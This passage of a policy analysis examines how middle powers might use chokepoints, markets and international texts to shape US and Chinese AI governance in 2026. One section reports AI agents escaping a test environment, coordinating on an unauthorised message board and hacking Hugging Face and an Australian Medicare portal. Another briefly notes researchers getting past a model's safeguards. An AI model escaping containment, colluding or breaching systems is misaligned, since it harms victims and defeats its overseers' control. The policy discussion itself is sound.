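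The Dutch government has fought the bill in public. Its trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, went to Washington in June to lobby Congress as well as the administration, a step he called "exceptional" (quoted in The Straits Times, *Netherlands lobbies US to drop chip curbs targeting ASML sales*). In November the government described the bill's reach as unacceptable between partners (Stanciuc, 2026, *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*). The EU's trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, then backed the Dutch and insisted that controls among allies should be "agreed not imposed" (The Star, 2026, *EU backs Netherlands in fight over US curbs on ASML's China business*). Prime Minister Rob Jetten called the bill "extremely unwise". China has an interest in publicising the quarrel, and its state media outlet People's Daily Online did so at length (2026, *U.S. push to rein in ASML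 sparks backlash over long-arm jurisdiction*).

Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that by early December congressional leaders had still agreed to put the bill in the annual defence act, which almost always passes. They softened one provision. An earlier text banned ASML from servicing restricted machines in China, but the new one would allow it with American permission. Dutch lobbying may have helped, but the American toolmaker Applied Materials also earns a large share of its revenue in China and had the same reason to want a change. Zhang describes a Senate text that already allowed companies to apply for servicing licences but required officials to deny them. If that requirement survives, the change will make little practical difference.

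Washington needs allied consent less than it did in 2019, because it now claims authority over almost any machine that contains American parts or technology. Allies can still make enforcement slower and more costly, but they have not shown that they can stop a policy that Congress and the administration both want.

Allied governments may have more power over a decision to relax export controls. If the United States offered China access to chipmaking machines in return for limits on AI, the Dutch government could veto that part of the deal by refusing to license ASML's exports, though its recent complaints suggest that it would be glad to sell.

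### Taiwanese chips and South Korean memory

TSMC earned about 70 per cent of the world's contract chipmaking revenue in 2025, and its share of the most advanced AI chips is higher. It makes Nvidia's AI chips, which most American developers rely on. If Taiwan withheld these chips, it would mainly hurt the United States, since American and Taiwanese export rules already keep the best of them from Chinese AI companies. The United States would feel the shortage within months, because a wafer takes roughly three months to process and TSMC's plants in Arizona could replace only part of the supply.

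Taiwan controls the strongest chokepoint in the AI supply chain, but it is badly placed to threaten Washington with it. North American customers provide around three-quarters of TSMC's revenue, and Taiwan needs American weapons to deter a Chinese attack. It also has no seat at the UN or the G20, where it might attach a demand to such a threat.

South Korea could withhold high-bandwidth memory, stacks of chips that supply data to an AI processor fast enough to keep it from sitting idle. SK Hynix and Samsung had about four-fifths of the market in 2025, and the American company Micron had most of the rest. Micron would need at least a few years to replace the two companies' output, so a refusal to sell would soon delay the production of American AI processors. It would also end some of the Korean companies' most profitable sales.

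The United States can readily retaliate against South Korea. Samsung and SK Hynix run large memory-chip plants in China that need American tools, and in 2025 the United States replaced the companies' standing permission to import these tools with yearly approvals. South Korea also hosts American troops who help deter North Korea.

Researchers disagree about how openly governments should use their control of chokepoints. Winter-Levy and his co-authors think this leverage is valuable in almost any future, and most valuable if AI advances quickly and the best models stay far ahead of the rest, because Washington would then have the strongest reasons to keep its models at home. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) warns that using chokepoints to apply pressure would invite a confrontation. The United States could respond with licence conditions on advanced chips, with tariffs, or by bringing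 defence into the dispute. Brookings would rather rely on mutual dependence to give both sides a reason for restraint. That may preserve access to American models, because Washington would know what a cut-off could provoke. It is less likely to win new limits on AI, because a government would have to demand them and threaten consequences for refusal.

### Minerals and sites for data centres

China has most of the leverage over minerals. The International Energy Agency found in 2025 that China was the leading refiner of 19 of 20 strategic minerals, with an average share of about 70 per cent. Beijing used this position in October 2025, when it announced broad export controls on rare earths, a group of metals that manufacturers need for magnets and chip equipment. Within weeks, the two powers traded concessions without needing an ally's consent. Trump agreed to suspend for a year a rule that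 extended American export controls to affiliates of blacklisted Chinese companies, and China suspended its new mineral controls.

Middle powers that mine minerals are in a weaker position. Australia, Chile and Indonesia could withhold ore, but much of it goes to Chinese refineries, so the loss would affect China first. Stockpiles would delay the effect by months, while the mining countries would lose export income from the first day. They would gain more leverage over both powers by refining the ore themselves, but a refinery takes years to build. Wealthier allies are exposed too, since China could respond to further Dutch controls by cutting exports of raw materials to Europe.

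Foreign data centre sites matter to both the United States and China. American companies build abroad where they can find electricity, customers or willing investors, and Chinese companies rent computing power abroad on chips they are not allowed to buy. A host government that refused new permits would slow expansion over several years. Shutting down a running data centre would disrupt its users at once, but would also deter future investors.

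Washington is trying to track advanced chips overseas without relying on the countries that host them. Eastland reports that in November 2026 the Commerce Department took a first step towards blocking Chinese companies from large clusters of chips overseas. The Chip Security Act, another bill in the defence package, would require exported AI chips to carry a mechanism that reveals their location or helps exporters keep track of them. Nvidia has announced that many cloud companies outside the United States must use its software, which can locate processors for American government audits. If such tracking works, a host country's refusal to count the chips on its soil will matter less, but an industry group that includes Nvidia had earlier warned that it was untested and possibly infeasible.

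### The EU market and independent testing

The European Union can withhold access to a market of about 450 million people. Its AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models, wherever they are based, to assess serious risks and report serious incidents. The European Commission can fine a company up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover and, as a last resort, order it to withdraw a model. American developers have far more AI revenue to lose than Chinese ones, so these powers mainly affect the United States.

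An order to withdraw a model from Europe would take effect quickly, but it would hurt European customers as well as the developer, because they would lose access to the model the same day. The harm to Europe would grow with the advantage of frontier models over the alternatives. Brookings accepts that the EU has changed how large American technology companies behave by controlling access to its market, but it describes regulation without independent capability as "dependence management". A fine would harm Europe less than a ban, although a company could respond to either by launching its next model elsewhere first.

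Britain has a different asset in its AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models. It helped test Fable 5 before launch, alongside the American government and private organisations, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The testers spent thousands of hours in total trying to get around the model's safeguards.

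The institute depends on developers for access, because British law does not require them to submit their models. If it refused to test a model, the developer would lose a respected opinion but could still launch on time, while Britain would lose early knowledge of dangerous capabilities. The institute would be harder to replace if an agreement called for expert testers from outside the United States and China, though Beijing might object to testers from an American ally. British participation did not protect British users in June 2026, when they lost access to the model along with everyone else.

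### Eighteen days without Fable and Mythos

*Fable's Return and Fallout* recounts that in April 2026 Anthropic offered a preview of Mythos, its strongest model, only to selected governments and to companies that maintain critical infrastructure, so that they could find and fix weaknesses before attackers did. On 9 June it released Fable 5 worldwide, with safeguards that blocked certain questions on cybersecurity and biology. Researchers at Amazon then got Fable to give them information about carrying out a cyberattack.

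The order to end foreign access reached Anthropic on the afternoon of 12 June and covered even the company's foreign employees. Anthropic switched off both models for everyone that day because it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. The law firm Greenberg Traurig described the order as the first known American use of export-control powers in this way. The order had its full effect within hours, whereas a Dutch refusal to service machines in China would take a year or more.

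The order made no distinction between allies and adversaries. Thomas Regnier, the Commission's spokesman for technological sovereignty, warned that emergency measures must "not be discriminatory against partners" (The Decoder, *Anthropic shutdown sparks sovereignty debate across Europe*). Henna Virkkunen, the EU's digital commissioner, wrote that Europe was an economic opportunity and not a security risk (News.at, *EU-Kommission kritisiert US-Sperre für KI-Modelle*, 2026). The G7 leaders met in Evian, France, three days after the order. Andrea Renda of the Centre for European Policy Studies told Fortune (2026) that the other six members were "quite annoyed and upset" with the United States.

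Allied governments responded by asking for access to American AI models. Several delegations discussed an exception for "trusted partners" with the American commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, according to diplomats cited in Arab News' *G7 leaders discuss 'trusted partners' access to cutting-edge US AI models* (2026). Al Majalla's *The G7 grapples with the politics of AI access* describes how the French president, Emmanuel Macron, wanted access to Mythos so that Europe could defend its energy, water and health networks. He also raised the matter with Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, according to Bloomberg's *Macron Seeks Way Around Trump's Ban on Anthropic's AI Models* (2026). The president of the European Commission, Ursula von der Leyen, argued that Europe and America had "complementary strengths" and a shared interest in using the best models safely, The National (2026) reported.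 These public appeals included no threat to withhold ASML's machines or close the European market.

On 26 June Washington allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 to selected American organisations. It lifted the controls on both Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on 30 June, after Anthropic added safeguards against the technique Amazon's researchers had found. Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Foreign partners in the Mythos programme still had to wait while Anthropic discussed their access with the government, according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. Sobhan (2026) reported in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that the government also asked OpenAI to limit its new model, GPT-5.6, to vetted partners at first.

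The terms of the settlement suggest a bargain between Washington and Anthropic. The company changed its safeguards, and American organisations regained access to Mythos first. Allied complaints may have made a long suspension less attractive to American officials, but the published terms give allies no guarantee against another.

### How dependent firms press for fewer limits

Hirschman also noticed that dependence changes politics inside the weaker country. Exporters that rely on a powerful country's market urge their own government to stay on good terms with that country. Companies that rely on foreign AI have a similar motive. The Indian company Tata Consultancy Services, which builds software for banks and public bodies, has arranged to give Anthropic's Claude models to 50,000 of its employees in 56 countries and to use them to build products for its clients. If an international agreement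 delayed the next model or restricted who could use it, such a company would have reason to complain to its government.

On the supply side, ASML stood to lose revenue from stricter export controls, and the Dutch government took up its case in Washington. The government was also acting on its own views about sovereignty.

European companies have lobbied against limits on AI. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 of them, including ASML, Airbus and the French AI developer Mistral, asked the European Commission to suspend major parts of the AI Act for two years. They represented companies that mainly use AI as well as companies that sell it, and they complained that the rules were unclear and would make Europe less competitive.

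The Commission refused at the time. But in November 2025 it proposed delaying the act's rules for high-risk systems, such as those that help select job applicants, by up to 16 months. American pressure is one possible explanation. In August Trump had threatened tariffs and limits on chip exports against countries whose digital rules he considered unfair to American companies. In November the *Financial Times* cited a senior EU official as saying that Brussels was discussing changes to the AI Act with his administration. Days after the proposal, Lutnick said that the EU would have to change its digital rules to get lower tariffs on steel and aluminium.

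Europe also had its own reasons for delay. Mario Draghi, a former Italian prime minister, had called for simpler technology rules in a report for the Commission in September 2024, before Trump's re-election. The technical standards that companies needed in order to comply were late. The Commission also kept enforcing other digital rules despite American threats, and in December 2025 it fined Elon Musk's social network X €120 million. Trade pressure probably strengthened a case for delay that European companies and officials were already making. The evidence does not show that the Commission would have kept its original timetable without that pressure.

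The proposal did not postpone the AI Act's duties for developers of general-purpose models, which had applied since August 2025. Those duties are the part of the law that matters most for frontier AI. If the EU had given them up in return for lower tariffs, that would be much stronger evidence that Washington can use tariffs to get European limits lifted.

### Whether other models reduce dependence

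Models with public weights, many of the best of which are Chinese, offer some protection against an American cut-off. A downloaded copy may be good enough for translation, customer service and much ordinary programming. This gives dependent states somewhat more freedom to disagree with Washington.

Open-weight models give less protection where having the best model matters most. Macron wanted Mythos for cyber defence, and a defender with a weaker model may miss flaws that an attacker with a stronger one can find. Regulators and security services may also refuse to run Chinese software in a power grid or hospital, whatever its price. Matthias Hein of the University of Tübingen warned that nobody should count on companies to keep publishing their weights. If they stopped, a country would keep the copies it had, but those would soon fall behind newer models.

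After the June suspension, European researchers disagreed about whether to build models at home. Konrad Rieck of the Technical University of Berlin argued that Europe must develop and run its own. Paul Röttger of the Oxford Internet Institute replied, in effect, that Europe could not compete with Mythos or Fable and should instead secure access through contracts tied to data-centre investment and backed by credible trade threats. His plan would use Europe's existing leverage, but it needs governments willing to carry out the threats.

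The spending figures support Röttger's doubts. In July 2026 the EU offered up to €10 billion of public money for large AI computing centres and hoped to attract at least €20 billion from private investors. Brookings expects five American companies to spend more than $700 billion in 2026, much of it on infrastructure for AI. South Korea has done better with limited means, and four of its models joined Epoch AI's list of notable models in the first half of 2026. Brookings judges that they do not yet match the best American and Chinese systems.

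Countries that build their own models still depend on American-designed chips. Noetra, a Japanese project to build models for robots and factories, plans to use about 27,500 Nvidia processors. Washington could not switch off a model that Noetra had already trained, but it could refuse the chips for the next one. Downloaded Chinese models also need chips, and outside China those usually come from American designers. Japan or South Korea could respond to a refusal by withholding chipmaking equipment or memory chips, but that would cause a much wider rupture with the country that helps defend them.

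## Shared interests, joint demands and what the two powers accepted

A threat to withhold chips or machines is hard to believe when one government would bear the whole loss. In the earlier example, the Netherlands valued mandatory tests of frontier models at 4 and would have lost 10 by stopping deliveries of chipmaking machines. If three governments each valued the tests at 4 and split that loss evenly, each would lose about 3.3, and the threat would become believable. Governments will share a loss this way only if they want the same thing and want it enough to accept their part of it.

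### What makes an interest vital and shared

An interest is vital if a government would accept a serious loss to protect it. An AI risk gives governments a shared vital interest only if the harm would cross borders, no state could prevent it alone, and it would threaten everyone regardless of which country leads in AI. Many AI risks that worry governments everywhere do not meet all three conditions.

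Governments have little reason to help prevent harm that stays inside another country, and a state that can prevent a harm by itself doesn't need a coalition. For example, a government worried about chatbots in its schools can ban them there. The condition about leadership excludes much of what Washington and Beijing mean by AI risk, because each worries about the other's use of AI in weapons but would worry much less if its own side were far ahead. A system that escapes its developer's control could do damage abroad whether it came from California or Hangzhou.

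Access to the best models is a vital interest for many dependent states, but the United States does not share that interest. In June 2026 European governments wanted access to Mythos, while Washington wanted to keep it within the United States. Macron argued at the G7 summit that the two sides' interests coincided because nobody would buy American AI that might be shut off at any moment, according to Japan Today's *At G7, Macron says he expects progress on broadening access*. That gives American officials a commercial reason to supply allies, but they could still decide that keeping a dangerous model away from foreigners was worth the lost sales.

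Even governments with a shared interest may leave others to make the sacrifice. With three governments in the example, none can drop out without ending the threat, because the remaining two would each have to give up 5 to gain 4. If a fourth joined, any one could leave and the other three would still find the threat worth making. A larger coalition can withhold more, but each member has more reason to leave the sacrifice to the others.

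### The Hugging Face and Medicare breaches

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little supervision, had escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI software. The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control* reports that Anthropic and Meta also admitted that their models had hacked other organisations during tests. METR, which measures what AI agents can do, found in its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 supposedly isolated OpenAI agents had communicated on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack on Hugging Face. An OpenAI agent also breached a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme.

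The Medicare breach is the clearer example of cross-border harm, since an American company's system got into an Australian public service. Hugging Face is itself an American company, though developers in many countries rely on it. Both incidents would have been just as dangerous if a Chinese company had built the agents.

It is less clear that no state could have prevented these breaches alone. Australia can make its portals harder to break into, but it cannot supervise tests inside an American laboratory, whereas the United States can because it has legal authority over OpenAI. American officials who worry about accidents at American companies could regulate those companies. They need other governments' help mainly with accidents at foreign companies, and almost all the foreign companies at the frontier are Chinese. The interest is shared, but it therefore gives Washington a stronger reason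 to talk to Beijing than to Canberra.

US Senator Josh Hawley opened an investigation of OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, according to Axios's *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face breach* (2026). The Trump administration did not change its approach to international rules. At a G20 meeting at the start of September, less than two months after the attack, it asked other governments to avoid writing entirely new AI regulations.

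Australia endorsed the American principles at that meeting along with the rest of the G20. On 21 September its prime minister, Anthony Albanese, signed the Finnish and Norwegian statement calling for mandatory tests and shared reports of serious incidents. The statement refers to AI systems that gained unauthorised access to real systems, but it does not name Medicare or Hugging Face, so it is uncertain how much either breach influenced him. Signing required very little of Australia, so it does not show that the government considered the matter vital.

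### What the Call for Control asks for

The Norwegian prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, explained his reasons a week before the launch. He told a news agency quoted in Digi.no's *KI-advarsler har fått Støre til å ringe utlandet* (2026) that the government would have stepped in if the heads of three arms companies had announced that they were losing control of their products. Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, gave a reason closer to a shared interest. He wrote that effective safeguards need international cooperation because the risks cross borders.

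The Call for Control makes three demands, each addressed to a different group.

- Companies should develop transparent safety protocols, including mandatory testing before release and independent evaluation. Qualified evaluators should have enough access to judge the risks.
- Governments and regional organisations should coordinate common standards and share reports of serious safety incidents. They should also ensure that countries in every region have access to scientific expertise and trusted evaluation.
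- UN members should build on existing international mechanisms and explore creating an institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI systems cross certain capability thresholds.

Companies are an odd target for the demand for mandatory testing, because a company can promise to test its own models but cannot oblige its competitors to do the same. Only governments can make a test mandatory, and most frontier developers answer to the American or Chinese government. The EU can also set conditions for models sold in Europe, as its AI Act already does.

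The signatories could meet much of the demand on governments by working among themselves. Denmark and Kenya, for example, could agree on an incident-reporting form without consulting the United States. But the most useful reports would come from the companies that build the models, and most of those are American or Chinese.

Støre compared the proposed institution to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, according to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026). The proposal's text is more modest, asking UN members only to "explore" an institution that could "enable verification". The nuclear agency's inspectors need the consent of the states they visit. A majority of UN members could create an AI body over American objections, but that body would need American permission to enter an American data centre.

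Matthias Spielkamp, who runs the Berlin group AlgorithmWatch, objects to the whole approach. He thinks governments are losing control of companies, not of a technology, and that a world treaty would take years to negotiate while the companies carried on. cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI* reports that he would instead enforce existing European and anti-hacking laws, with prison sentences for executives or fines in the billions. The EU could do part of this on its own. But a prosecution would come after the damage, and most of the other signatories have less power than the EU to punish a company based in California.

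### Who signed, and when

News reports differ on who signed, especially on France. The Finnish president's office published the list at the launch on 21 September 2026. It has 22 names: two Finnish leaders, one leader or foreign minister from each of 19 other countries, and the president of the European Commission.

| Group | Signatories at the launch |
|---|---|
| Nordic and Baltic | Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Iceland, Latvia, Norway |
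| Other European | Germany, Ireland, Moldova, Netherlands, Spain, European Commission |
| Middle East and Central Asia | Bahrain, Kazakhstan, Türkiye, United Arab Emirates |
| Africa | Kenya, South Africa |
| Asia-Pacific and North America | Australia, Canada, Singapore |

France, Britain, China and the United States are not on the list. The office's Finnish-language release, *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), also counts 22 leaders from 20 countries. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that a day later the Dutch government published a version with 21 countries and the Commission. The statement was open to new signatories, so the number could rise after the launch.

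Some of the confusion may come from a second text with a similar name. In November 2026 France launched its own Paris Call for AI Safety, which it signed with five countries that had already signed the Call for Control.

Twelve of the 20 countries are American allies, eleven of them in NATO plus Australia. The list therefore shows that governments can disagree publicly with Washington about AI oversight without leaving its alliances, but not how far they would go if Washington punished them for it.

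### The summits from Bletchley to New Delhi

The Call for Control followed four summits at which governments had discussed the dangers of frontier AI. The first took place at Bletchley Park in November 2023. *World first AI safety deal exposes agenda set in Silicon Valley* records that 28 countries and the EU signed its declaration, which recognised that frontier AI could pose substantial risks. The United States and China both signed. Some critics thought the summit's fears were exaggerated and reflected the priorities of technology companies. Neither leading power accepted a duty or gave anything up, so the declaration is evidence of agreement about a problem rather than of a constraint.

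At the Seoul summit of May 2024, governments tried to turn this agreement into something they could measure. According to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, 27 nations committed to developing shared thresholds, including the point at which a model's capabilities would pose "severe risks" without safeguards, for example by helping someone build biological or chemical weapons. The text also listed factors that a risk assessment might consider, such as a model's capabilities, foreseeable misuse and resistance to attack. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 27 nations and EU to set red lines* found the text short on specifics. The United States signed the statement, but China did not.

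The shared thresholds still did not exist more than two years later. The Call for Control proposes an institution that would convene states when AI systems cross capability thresholds, but it leaves those thresholds to later negotiations.

At the Paris summit in February 2025, China was one of 61 countries that initially signed a declaration on "open", "inclusive" and "ethical" AI, while the United States and Britain refused. The declaration called for a global dialogue on governance and warned against concentrating the market in a few companies. JD Vance, the American vice-president, told the summit that excessive regulation could kill a growing industry. The British government cited the national interest, according to PressAfrik's *Sommet de Paris*. The other governments published the text anyway, but the number of signatories did not persuade the United States to join.

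The United States, which had stayed out of the Paris declaration, endorsed the declaration of the February 2026 New Delhi summit, as did China. The New Delhi declaration relied on voluntary measures and had little that the Trump administration opposed. The texts suggest that the governments that wanted more regulation gave way between the two summits, lowering their demands until the United States could agree.

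### The United Nations panel and dialogue

A large majority at the UN can go ahead with a body even if the United States votes against it. The UN traces its efforts on AI to a warning by Secretary-General António Guterres in 2017. Member states agreed in the 2024 Global Digital Compact to set up a scientific panel and a yearly dialogue on AI governance. In February 2025 the five Nordic countries jointly welcomed the start of consultations on both (Permanent Mission of Sweden to the UN, *Nordic Statement at the Intergovernmental consultations on the Independent International Scientific Panel*, 2025). Finland and Norway were therefore working through the UN long before they launched their own statement.

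The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI reviews evidence for governments. The General Assembly created it in August 2025 without a vote and appointed its 40 members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2. The United States voted against and China voted in favour. In June the panel warned that AI could cause catastrophic harm.

The panel published its first thematic brief, on AI safety and the loss of human control, on the day Finland and Norway launched the Call for Control at UN headquarters. Guterres welcomed both documents and encouraged experts from frontier AI companies to work with the panel, according to WAM's *Guterres welcomes global call to control frontier AI models* (2026). Asianet Newsable's *UN Chief Welcomes Call for Control of Frontier AI Models by Finland* (2026) reports that a few days earlier he had named runaway AI as one of three existential threats, alongside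 the climate crisis and inequality.

The panel started work despite the American vote against its members, but it has not forced the United States to do anything. It can gather evidence that a risk is real and that the country leading in AI would suffer too. Convincing American officials with that evidence would be persuasion rather than constraint. The panel might still help a coalition by giving its members the same account of the danger, since governments that disagree about it will also disagree about how much they should give up to reduce it.

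China supported the UN panel but did not sign the Call for Control, although the Call also advocates a larger UN role. Beijing may have objected to independent evaluation of Chinese models or to verification, or it may have seen no benefit in joining a list made up mainly of American allies. Its absence fits the earlier suggestion that China's general support for the UN is weak evidence that it would accept inspections.

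### The G20 and the Carolina Principles

In Johannesburg in November 2025, every G20 member except the United States adopted a declaration that linked AI to economic development and asked for help for poorer countries. The Atlantic Council's *The G20 is moving forward on global AI governance* read this as a sign that others would write the rules if the United States stayed away.

Ten months later, when the United States held the G20 presidency, all the members endorsed its Carolina Principles, which included the advice it had wanted against new AI oversight bodies. The presidency gave the United States control of the agenda and probably of the first draft. The governments that had adopted the Johannesburg declaration still endorsed American principles with a very different emphasis.

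Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that getting everyone to agree took an "enormous amount of work". This suggests that some members resisted. They may have softened the text, but nobody outside the talks can tell without earlier drafts. White House science adviser Michael Kratsios announced that China had signed but gave reporters no copy of the document, according to The Indian Express' *US urges G20 to adopt lighter AI regulation*.

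Beijing gave its endorsement but still seemed to distrust American policy on AI safety. Business Standard reported that in the same week, a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster accused the United States of using safety limits to assert control over AI. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, asked the G20 officials to set up safety tests. The principles did call for governments and companies to vet new technologies together, but this guidance was voluntary.

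Australia, Canada, Germany, Türkiye and the EU endorsed the Carolina Principles, and within three weeks they or their leaders also signed the Call for Control. The two texts do not flatly contradict each other, because a government could avoid a new national regulator and still want a UN institution. But these governments did not use their consent in the G20 to obtain the institution they asked for at the UN.

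As of early December 2026, leaders were due to consider the principles at the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December. Cotidianul's *SUA nu îi invită pe șefii FMI și Băncii Mondiale* (2026) reports that Washington has narrowed the agenda to its economic priorities and has not invited the heads of the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank. Patrick's *G20 summit in Miami perfect 'backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting'* (2026) reports that, as early as July, sources described the summit as a backdrop for a meeting between Trump and Xi.

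The Rio Times' *G20 Heads to Miami Without a Consensus* reports that G20 foreign ministers failed to agree on a joint text in Atlanta on 31 October, so the United States published its own statement. US Secretary of State Marco Rubio blamed divisions over current wars. If the leaders also fail to adopt a joint text, that alone will not show that anyone blocked the AI principles. A text that dropped the advice against new oversight bodies after a member objected to it would be stronger evidence.

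### The Paris Call and the Manchester Compact

Neither France nor Britain joined the launch list of the Call for Control, and both have since pursued their own plans. On 9 November 2026 Macron held a meeting with about 50 participants, including leaders from eight other countries, the American treasury secretary and executives from seven AI companies. The meeting produced the Paris Call for AI Safety, which ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026) describes in detail.

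Its signatories promised a common framework for evaluating the most advanced models. The tests would cover whether models could help with cyberattacks or with nuclear, radiological, biological and chemical weapons, as well as the risk of loss of control. Signatories would publish non-sensitive results in a shared public repository. They also promised to improve warnings about serious incidents, and governments would set up confidential channels for whistleblowers.

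Developers agreed to disclose known risks, give qualified outside experts access and have ways to interrupt their systems. Policymakers agreed to clarify who is responsible for large-scale damage, including cross-border damage. This could eventually help in cases such as the Medicare breach, where the victim and the developer are in different countries.

Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway signed, along with companies and civil society groups, according to Al Bayan's *ماكرون يدفع نحو تشديد الرقابة على الذكاء الاصطناعي*. The United States, Britain and Japan took part but are not among the six. Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, stressed that states could monitor models in different ways, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026).

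Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI were among the companies that signed. Six governments got promises from American developers without the US government signing. This may secure tests faster than a treaty would, since the companies control access to their models. But the French presidency's announcement included no timetable or penalties. The American government could also stop a company from keeping its promise, as the export order of June 2026 showed.

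Britain is trying to bring the United States and China into one AI agreement. *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in September Prime Minister Andy Burnham presented Britain as an "honest broker" that would use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a global deal. That role may explain why Britain has not signed texts that Washington and Beijing avoid.

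On 30 November Burnham proposed a Manchester Compact that would cover human intervention, incident reporting and independent safety checks, according to EconoTimes' *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI at Center* (2026). These topics overlap with the Call for Control's demands on companies and governments.

Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), relaying Politico, lists the obstacles as American reservations, Chinese ambitions, pressure from technology companies, disagreements inside the British government and a tight timetable. As chair of the G20, Britain can choose the subject and write a draft, but it has no more power than other members to make the United States consent. In the terms used earlier, a state whose ideal strictness is 0 would refuse any positive limit. If Washington holds that position, no Compact with binding limits could pass by consensus.

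Britain could gain some leverage by passing its own law first. A legal duty to submit models for testing, which is now voluntary, would give Britain something to adjust in a negotiation and leave it with some rules if the G20 talks failed. The government will instead seek an international agreement before it introduces a dedicated AI law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). That avoids an early quarrel with Washington and with developers, who might launch elsewhere first, but it also gives the United States less to lose if the talks fail.

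### Demands and results

The table shows whether each demand led to a block, an amendment, a delay or the entry of a leading power that would otherwise have stayed out. The Carolina Principles are an American demand on other states. The demands in the other rows came from a host government or a group of states.

| Demand | Forum | US response | Chinese response | Effect on the leading powers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
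| Recognise the risks of frontier AI | Bletchley, 2023 | Signed | Signed | None shown; the text imposed no duty |
| Develop shared thresholds for severe risks | Seoul, 2024 | Signed | Did not sign | None shown |
| Hold a global dialogue and avoid market concentration | Paris, 2025 | Refused | Signed | None; others published without the US |
| Link AI to development | G20, Johannesburg, 2025 | Boycotted | Adopted | None; others published without the US |
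| Take voluntary measures on trusted AI | New Delhi, 2026 | Endorsed | Endorsed | US joined, but the text was undemanding |
| Appoint the members of the scientific panel | UN, 2026 | Voted against | Voted in favour | None; others appointed them despite the US vote |
| Avoid new AI oversight bodies | G20, Carolina Principles, 2026 | Proposed | Endorsed | No amendment visible |
| Require tests, share incident reports and explore a UN institution | Call for Control, 2026 | Did not sign | Did not sign | None by early December |
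| Evaluate models independently and clarify liability | Paris Call, 2026 | Took part, did not sign | Not a signatory | None on either state; some US companies made promises |
| Agree on human intervention, incident reports and safety checks | Manchester Compact, planned for 2027 | Has reservations | Has its own ambitions | Too early to judge |

A summit text might also have affected agreements between the two powers, such as the channel for AI incidents they announced in September 2026. No document in this record connects that channel to a demand by a third government.

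### Whether statements can become binding norms

Supporters of these statements can reply that the table measures results too soon, because a text that constrained nobody in 2026 could matter a great deal in 2036. Governments may repeat a voluntary promise until it becomes a norm, a shared expectation about how states should behave, and breaking it damages their reputation. Legislators may later write the promise into law.

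The G20 provides some evidence of repetition. In *The G20's Quiet Rebuttal to the AI Arms Race*, Turobov (2025) examined 71 official documents, from China's presidency in 2016 to Brazil's in 2024. He found no language of competition, race or rivalry in their passages on AI governance, and he argues that each presidency built on the work of earlier ones. For example, Japan's presidency produced non-binding AI principles in 2019, and later documents repeated its view that AI should be centred on people.

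This is good evidence that the wording lasted, but weaker evidence that it changed anyone's behaviour. Diplomats who need everyone's consent would probably remove a sentence calling other members rivals. Washington restricted China's access to chips during the same years, so the two powers were competing intensely while G20 documents used cooperative language.

The 2019 principles also provide a better example of a voluntary agreement influencing law. The G20 took them from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries. In 2023 the OECD revised its definition of an AI system, and EU legislators adopted a very similar one in the AI Act, which carries heavy fines. But the EU had proposed the law in 2021 for its own reasons and would have needed a definition anyway. This suggests that such statements can provide material for governments that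 already want to legislate, which the Trump administration does not.

Testing institutions have also lasted. The Seoul statement proposed that national AI safety institutes share evaluation methods, and the Paris Call of 2026 builds on an international network that does this work. If an agreement ever required independent tests, governments could start from existing methods. This makes a binding agreement easier to carry out, but it doesn't give a reluctant power a new reason to accept one.

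The main evidence on the other side is how easily governments have changed position. The United States signed at Bletchley and Seoul under Biden, then refused in Paris under Trump, and no reported penalty followed. Norms can also develop in the direction Washington prefers. If repetition makes a voluntary text more powerful, repeating the Carolina Principles, which every G20 member has already endorsed, would make new oversight bodies harder to create.

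Voluntary texts have led to treaties in other fields, but often slowly. The UN adopted the Universal Declaration of Human Rights in 1948, and the two treaties that made most of its rights binding took effect in 1976. An AI norm might develop faster after a serious accident. The breaches of 2026 led some governments to ask for more oversight, but they did not persuade the United States to support an international body.

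## Alliance ties and what nuclear arms talks show about them

Nuclear arms talks are better evidence than voluntary AI texts of what happens when allies object to a binding agreement, because the AI texts have required little of Washington and Beijing. From 1958 to 1987, the United States and the Soviet Union negotiated limits on their most dangerous weapons while American allies tried to change the terms. Many of the files are now open, so historians can compare what Washington first wanted with what it signed.

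### Abandonment and entrapment

Allies fear both abandonment, in which a partner fails to help when it matters, and entrapment, in which a partner drags them into a conflict they have no interest in fighting. The political scientist Glenn Snyder argued in his 1984 article *The Security Dilemma in Alliance Politics* that reducing one danger usually increases the other. Firm support keeps a partner loyal but may encourage it to take risks. If a state holds back, its partner becomes more careful but may look for other allies.

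The same choice affects relations with the opponent. A treaty with Moscow made war less likely, which reduced the danger of entrapment, but some Europeans saw it as the first step in an American withdrawal.

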